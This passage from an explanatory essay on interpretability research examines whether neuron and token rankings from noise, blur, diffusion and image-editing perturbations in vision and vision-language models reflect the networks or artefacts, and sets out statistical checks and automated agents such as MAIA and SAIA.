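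So even these heads were mostly specific to the image or the text. The BLIP head that mattered with either corruption links a word to the part of the picture that shows the object. The seven such heads in LLaVA-1.5 reduce attention to a few uninformative patches that would otherwise receive a very large share of it.

### A return to noise in 2025

In November 2025, Li, Ye and colleagues returned to Gaussian noise in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, adding it to the whole image instead of using image pairs. They used 500 photographs and asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, whether particular objects were present. They criticise NOTICE for overlooking the tokens that represent the image. They wanted a more complete analysis than earlier studies, so they restored attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and whole token states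 in every layer, for seven groups of image and text tokens.

This explains why they ran a new study, but they give no argument for using noise rather than image pairs, which would also have allowed them to restore image tokens. They don't state how strong the noise was or report testing other levels. The individual scores are therefore hard to interpret, given how much the noise level mattered in the earlier experiments.

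Li and colleagues found that attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. Feed-forward layers mattered at every depth: early ones at the object's image tokens, middle ones at the words naming the object, and later ones at the last token. Golovanevsky and colleagues, who had also tested LLaVA-1.5 with Gaussian noise, reported that only the last feed-forward layer stood out. The two studies differed in their questions and in the tokens they restored, and may also have differed in the strength of the noise and where they added it. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but "Gaussian noise" is evidently too vague a description for another researcher to expect the same result.

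### Diffusion noise and blur

*Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, August 2026) used two corruptions on the same models to test whether the image tokens with the greatest effect on the output cover the object named in the text. It first tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. In 100 examples, the correlation between a token's recovered fraction and its patch's overlap with the object was only 0.062.

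They then tested larger vision-language models with blur and with diffusion noise, the random noise that image generators learn to remove. The table gives the correlation with overlap and the average recovered fraction of the top token. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, or six for InternVL.

| Model | Correlation, diffusion noise | Correlation, blur | Top token, diffusion noise | Top token, blur |
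|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.0001 | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.003 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.04 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.004 | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| InternVL | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.003 | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |

Every correlation is close to zero. S and colleagues conclude that causally important tokens are not consistently on the target object, and this conclusion holds with both corruptions.

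The top token's score is much less stable. Switching from diffusion noise to blur raises it from 0.54 to 0.80 in Qwen-2.5 but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.64 in LLaVA-1.5. These changes are suggestive but not conclusive because scores under diffusion noise vary widely. If the runs are independent, the averages differ by about 2.2 standard errors in Qwen-2.5 and 2.6 in LLaVA-1.5. The change in LLaVA-NeXT, from 0.32 to 0.51, is smaller but better supported, at about 5.3 standard errors. A sixth model, SmolVLM, went from 0.17 to −0.49, but S and colleagues ran it only once with each corruption and draw no firm conclusion from it.

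The spreads also mean that a researcher who ran Qwen-2.5 once with diffusion noise could easily have obtained 0.2 or 0.9 for the top token. Averaging over many runs reduces this random error, but it can't remove a systematic difference between noise and blur. As in DeepTest, part of that difference may come from the strength of the corruptions rather than their type.

These scores are for tokens at particular layers, and each token's state contains many numbers. The table also gives only the size of the largest effect, so the same token could rank first under both corruptions. The study therefore doesn't measure how much a ranking of neurons would change.

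Its main conclusion also has a weakness. S and colleagues measure overlap as the area shared by the patch and the box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. Their example token has a recovered fraction of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but its patch could lie completely inside the box. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence. Even so, attention moves information between tokens, so a token in a later layer may carry information about the object even if its patch shows only background.

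### Broad conclusions and component scores

In these results, the broad conclusion depends less on the choice of corruption than the score of one component does. The correlation between importance and object location stays near zero with both corruptions, although its sign changes in LLaVA-NeXT. A researcher can reasonably report this weak relation as a finding about the models, provided the measure of overlap is sound. In Qwen-2.5, however, one token restores 80% of the output with blur but 54% with the other corruption, so the 80% is a finding about Qwen-2.5 and blur together.

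A broad conclusion can still depend on the perturbation. The claim that BLIP's late layers matter most is as broad as the claim about object location, but Golovanevsky and colleagues found a different pattern when they replaced noise with image pairs. The middle-layer peak that Meng and colleagues found persisted under several kinds of noise but nearly disappeared with word swaps. Switching from noise to a meaningful replacement is therefore a harder test than switching between noise distributions. Results that agree across corruptions can also still be wrong if they share a mistake, such as a poor measure of overlap.

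Li and colleagues provide some practical evidence for the same distinction. They used their recovered fractions to design a method that copies activations from the middle layers of a vision-language model into later ones, so that the model would less often report objects that weren't in the picture. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a difficult set of yes-or-no questions from 79.0% to 85.2%. Restricting it to the first ten layers gave 78.5%, and to the last ten, 80.4%. But when they stopped weighting each layer's contribution by its recovered fraction, accuracy fell only to 84.4%.

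Knowing roughly which layers to use therefore helped much more than knowing their exact scores. The comparison comes from one model and one benchmark, and Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the method separately for each version. They also still used the recovered fractions to choose the layers, so the 84.4% shows only that the exact scores added little once they had found the right part of the network. The scores may still have been needed to find it.

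## How can a researcher tell whether a ranking is an artefact?

A ranking can reflect the perturbation more than the network, but with only 50 copies it can also be largely due to chance. A researcher should rule out chance first, because the rankings from noise and blur may differ no more than the rankings from two batches of the same noise.

### How high can an unrelated neuron score?

Even if a neuron's activation is unrelated to the output, its measured correlation on 50 copies will seldom be exactly zero. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 1/√(n − 1) for n copies, or 0.14 here. An unrelated neuron will therefore score above 0.28 about 5% of the time.

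A ranking makes this worse because the researcher looks at many neurons and keeps the highest scores. Lengerich and colleagues used 50 copies to rank layers of up to 512 channels. Fisher's transformation helps to work out how high the best of 512 unrelated neurons would score. It converts a correlation *r* into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

On this scale, the random error roughly follows a bell curve with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. For 50 copies, that is 1/√47, or 0.146.

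If the neurons are independent, the chance that all 512 stay below some threshold is one neuron's chance raised to the power 512. This is 50% when each neuron has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the threshold, which puts the threshold 3.2 standard errors from zero, at z = 3.2 × 0.146 = 0.47, or r = 0.44. So in half of such experiments, the top neuron would score above 0.44 even if no neuron had any relation to the output. The fifth neuron on the list would typically score about 0.36.

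Fisher's transformation also shows how many copies it takes to separate two neurons whose true correlations are 0.5 and 0.6. Their *z* values are 0.5493 and 0.6931, a gap of 0.1438. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √(2/(n − 3)). Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives

n − 3 = 8 ÷ 0.1438² ≈ 387

or about 390 copies. Even then, random error would hide the gap about half the time. With 50 copies, the experiment would put the two neurons in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

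### Neurons measured on the same copies

The figure of 390 comes from treating the two neurons' random errors as independent. The errors are usually related, because the researcher measures both neurons on the same copies and compares them with the same outputs. If the correlation between the two neurons is 0.9, most of the error cancels in the comparison, and the standard large-sample formula gives about 56 copies. If the correlation is zero, the formula gives about 440.

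Dependence between channels also changes the highest score expected by chance. Suppose the 512 channels form 20 groups, and the channels in each group always rise and fall together. There are then only 20 independent chances of a high score, so the typical maximum drops from 0.44 to 0.30. But about 25 channels would share that score, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Researchers seldom know in advance how the neurons are related. Three methods account for these relations automatically because they use the recorded table of activations and outputs.

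A researcher can test whether a high score is luck by shuffling the output column while leaving the activations in place. This pairs activations and outputs at random, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The researcher recalculates every neuron's score and records the highest, then repeats the whole process, with a new shuffle each time, until there are 1,000 maxima. An original score higher than 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be luck. For 512 independent neurons and 50 copies, that threshold would be about 0.51.

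Shuffling works only if the copies are interchangeable. If half have weak noise and half have strong noise, the researcher should shuffle within each half. Passing the test is also weak evidence against an artefact when the perturbation has few parameters, because most neurons then correlate with the output whether or not the output depends on them.

Researchers can measure how much selection inflates the top scores by splitting the copies in half. Among 512 unrelated neurons, the one that scores highest on the first 25 copies would typically score about 0.59 on those copies and about 0.14 on the other 25. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing neurons using one half and reporting their scores on the other.

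Bootstrapping estimates how secure each neuron's place in the ranking is. The researcher draws 50 whole rows from the table at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and ranks the neurons again. After 1,000 repetitions, a neuron that ranked in the top five 950 times has a fairly secure place there, while one that did so 400 times does not. However, bootstrapping only reuses the original copies, so a neuron that scored 0.44 by luck will keep scoring around 0.44. Bootstrapping therefore can't replace shuffling or new copies.

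### Six checks

Many researchers also check whether the part of the picture that a neuron responds to makes sense, but this is a weak check. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a picture, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy activated a given channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 60% of the time without any information about the channel, and 66% to 68% after seeing pictures that activated it strongly.

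The checks below are more demanding. Their order matters because the later ones need the earlier ones as a baseline.

1. Repeat the ranking with new random draws. This detects sampling error. New copies are cheap, so a researcher can usually afford several hundred.

2. Repeat it at several strengths, and plot each leading neuron's rank against the strength. This detects neurons that lead only at one setting. A neuron that climbs as the predictions drift towards unrelated classes may be responding to the noise itself, especially if it is inactive on the original photograph. A neuron that climbs while the prediction is still sensible may have a real effect that saturation hid at lower strengths.

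3. Repeat it with unrelated types of perturbation. This detects neurons that lead because of the noise's covariance, which enters the correlation formula directly. Gaussian and uniform pixel noise are too similar for this purpose, but noise, blur and brightness changes are a reasonable set. S and colleagues also warn against assuming that a single corruption is sufficient.

4. Compare the ranking with scores that need no perturbed set, such as conductance or the product of gradient and activation. This detects important neurons that the correlation missed because they stayed steady across the copies.

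5. Ablate the top neurons, and compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons of similar activation in the same layer. This detects neurons that vary with the output without influencing it. Matching the activations matters because removing a very active neuron disturbs the next layer more than removing a nearly silent one.

6. Repeat the ranking on other images of the class. This detects neurons that matter only because of something peculiar to one photograph.

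For the third check, the researcher can adjust the strength of each perturbation until the log-odds of the class have the same standard deviation across the copies. The perturbations then have equal effects on the output, although they may still disturb the hidden layers by different amounts. Blur and brightness also need more than one parameter, or almost every neuron will score close to 1. For example, the researcher could divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid and blur each square by a random amount, with soft borders to avoid adding edges. With 64 parameters, an unrelated neuron would typically score about 1/√64, or 0.13.

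Overlap between two rankings means little unless it is compared with chance. Two lists of five channels drawn at random from 256 share at least one channel about 9% of the time and two or more about 0.3% of the time. The overlap between lists from separate batches of the same noise gives an upper limit, because rankings from noise and blur are unlikely to agree more than that.

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) used checks similar to the last two. It measured how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons were the same across two to five images containing the same kind of object. It also perturbed the top five neurons and, for comparison, five random ones. A single random group doesn't show how much such groups vary, so about 20 would be better. If the top neurons have no special influence, the chance that their effect is larger than that of all 20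 groups is 1 in 21.

### A hypothetical study of a person detector

This section uses a hypothetical study with invented numbers. A detector correctly finds a person in a photograph of a woman on a pedestrian crossing. A researcher makes 50 copies of the photograph with pixel noise of 10 grey levels, ranks the 256 channels of one layer by their correlation with the log-odds of "person", and reports the top five as the channels responsible for the decision.

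| Check | Result that would support the ranking | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New draws | At least four of the five stay in the top ten on 400 new copies | Most of the five drop out |
| Strength | Their ranks stay roughly level from 5 to 20 grey levels | They lead only when the detector starts to miss the woman |
| Type | Blur and brightness give similar top channels | The lists overlap no more than random ones |
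| Scores without copies | All five also have large products of gradient and activation | The products are close to zero |
| Ablation | Removing the five lowers the log-odds more than removing any of 20 matched groups | The effect is within the range of the matched groups |
| Other photographs | The five also rank highly for most other people | They rank highly only when the photographs share something else |

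Failing the last check would be evidence against the claim that these channels generally detect people, but the ranking could still be right for the original photograph.

A ranking is more likely to hold up in part than to pass or fail completely. Suppose channels A to E score 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.43 and 0.41, and shuffling gives a threshold of 0.46. D and E score below the threshold, so they may be in the top five by chance. On 400 new copies, E's score falls to 0.08. D's falls to 0.33, which is above the new threshold but no longer in the top five.

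Channel B ranks 45th when the noise is 5 grey levels and first when it is 40. It barely activates on the original photograph, and ablating it on that photograph changes nothing, so it is probably responding to the noise. Channel C ranks 90th with blur and 140th with brightness changes. Ablating it lowers the log-odds by 0.4, but ablating some other channels with similar activation lowers them by 0.5.

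Only channel A passes the first five checks, and ablating it lowers the log-odds by 1.3. In the fourth check, however, channel F has the largest product of gradient and activation. Ablating F lowers the log-odds by 2.1, but its correlation was only 0.10 because its activation barely changed under noise. The original ranking's top five therefore included one influential channel and left out a more influential one.

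The researcher then tries 30 other photographs of people. Channel A is in the top five for 9 of the 10 photographs with a pedestrian crossing, but for only 2 of the 20 without one. The channel may be responding to the stripes on the road. The photographs differ in other ways too, so a better test would use a picture of the same woman on the same street with no crossing.

### Generated images and edits

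One way to make such a picture with a generative model is infilling. The researcher erases a region, and the model fills it with something that fits the surroundings. Repeating this with different regions and random seeds produces a set of perturbed copies that look more like photographs than copies with black squares do. But the model may put back what the researcher removed. If the rest of the picture suggests a crossing, the model may well draw another one.

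Text-guided editing is more specific. The researcher gives an editing model a picture and an instruction, such as "replace the crossing with plain asphalt", and compares the neuron's activation before and after the edit. The researcher doesn't need to compute a correlation, having chosen what to change.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates this approach for single neurons. MAIA uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to propose what a neuron responds to and to write programs that test that proposal. It usually starts with the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most. It can then generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion or edit existing ones with InstructPix2Pix, and it revises its description based on the activations. In one experiment it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse,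 and in another it compared bow ties on pets with bow ties on children.

The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They judged each description by whether it predicted which newly generated pictures would activate the neuron. MAIA's descriptions did better than those of MILAN, which runs no experiments, and were often as good as those written by human experts who used the same tools.

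The MAIA researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known preferences. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53%.

MAIA did best when it could use both real and generated pictures, and it improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion. Rott Shaham and colleagues take this as evidence that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. They may be right, but DALL-E 3 also made the test pictures, so part of the improvement could have come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test.

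A further experiment used a classifier that had learned to associate dog breeds with backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the breed alone. A simple classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 random neurons. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the neurons, because the experiment tested whether the chosen neurons were useful.

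### Later systems

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called SAIA, designed to find what a whole classifier or detector relies on. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA tests it by generating ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the scores don't separate clearly, it starts another round of experiments.

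SAIA reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crossings to detect pedestrians. Its average score was 0.54 on generated pictures with the relevant feature and 0.33 on those without it. Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with real photographs, for this and four other findings:

| Model and object | Generated pictures, with and without the feature | Real photographs, with and without the feature |
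|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |

The gap had the same direction in all five cases, which supports the findings, but its size differed. The gap for pedestrians was twice as large in real photographs, while the gap for wine glasses fell from 0.06 to 0.01. Real photographs aren't a perfect standard, because people away from crossings may also be smaller or further away.

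SAIA did poorly when either of two features was enough to activate a detector. Li and colleagues built five such detectors, including one that responded fully to benches that were wooden or on a beach. SAIA found both features in only one of the five. The same redundancy is a problem for methods that use small perturbations or ablate one neuron at a time.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited a driving model's camera images while keeping the car's past motion and intended route fixed, then measured the change in each internal feature (a combination of neurons). Some features responded systematically to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. To keep the edits plausible, an object detector first identified what was in the scene so that, for example, the editor added pedestrians only where a crossing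 was visible. The researchers also changed features directly, and the planned path and braking changed predictably. This tested the features' influence on the plan, which the edits alone couldn't do.

Two other papers from 2026 use generated pictures to check descriptions of neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* turns each hypothesis about a neuron in a monkey's visual system into 15 detailed picture descriptions, generates the pictures, and tests them on a computer model of the neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* criticises MAIA and similar methods for concentrating on pictures that strongly activate a neuron, since some neurons may have no well-defined function to describe.

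Sampling error remains a concern in these systems. Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that MAIA needs human supervision because it sometimes draws conclusions from small samples or favours evidence for its first idea. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts and instructs it to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time. The agent can run up to 25 rounds, but one to three edits are too few to show how much a neuron's response varies between them.

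An agent may also not need to look at neurons. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for examining a model's internals have brought no clear gains to such agents, which can also work from behaviour alone. Editing the picture and reading the output is enough to tell whether a detector relies on crossings.

### When the editor changes more than the researcher asked

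A researcher knows exactly what pixel noise changed, but can't assume that an editor followed its instruction exactly. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. Instructions to replace something worked better than instructions to remove it, but still produced errors. If an editor replaces the crossing with asphalt and also darkens the woman's coat, the researcher can't tell which change caused any fall in channel A's activation.

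*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) measures such errors automatically. It uses edits to test whether vision-language models depend on the evidence they cite for their answers. After each edit, a program outlines the target object and compares the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed noticeably. The researchers retry failed edits once and discard those that fail again.

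These limits are too loose for studying a single neuron. If the object covers a tenth of the picture, an edit could pass with almost 27 times as many changed pixels outside the object as inside it. A stricter limit on outside changes would help, and masks can also confine the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a gradient-based mask to restrict edits to the most relevant regions. But that method also preserves correlations between features, so changing one feature may change others that usually accompany it, which makes the picture more realistic but the experiment less controlled.

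The researcher could also make a control edit, using the same editor to repaint the crossing without changing its appearance. If A's activation falls by 3.0 when the crossing is removed and by 0.2 after the control edit, the crossing probably explains the difference. If it falls by 2.6 after the control edit, A is mostly responding to traces left by the editor.

The editor's training data can also introduce biases. Li and colleagues found that their image generator almost always produced a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". A researcher comparing ties with scarves could therefore be comparing men with a more mixed group, and a neuron that responds to men would appear to respond to ties.

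They tested how much this matters with a detector built to rely on the presence of a man. They forced the generator to draw men in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the relevant pictures. SAIA identified the detector's reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. In another test, they made half of the generation requests produce unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these corrupted trials. The results are encouraging, but the bias test covered only one detector and one well-known bias. An agent is less likely to detect a bias that it shares with the generator.

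Using a second editor can reveal some of these problems. Ding and colleagues compared two editors on one vision-language model and found that switching editors changed the overall score by only 0.01, while switching the language model that judged the answers changed it by 0.06 to 0.08. The overall score is an average over many edits, so two editors could still disagree about a particular neuron.

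### When different perturbations should give different rankings

Requiring rankings from different types of perturbation to agree makes sense when a researcher wants to know which neurons support a decision in general, but not when the question is about one type of perturbation. Suppose a drone's camera shakes in the wind, and its person detector misses people in blurred frames. An engineer who wants to know which neurons cause these misses should use blur, and a neuron that matters under blur but not under pixel noise may be one of them.

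In this case, theec engineer should also base the blur strength on the blur the camera produces, rather than matching the effects of different perturbations. The engineer still needs to repeat the test on other frames and include the streaks that real motion produces as well as smooth blur. Blur of varying width has only one parameter, so activation patching would be more informative than correlation. It would show which neurons let the detector find the person again when their activations are restored from the sharp frame.
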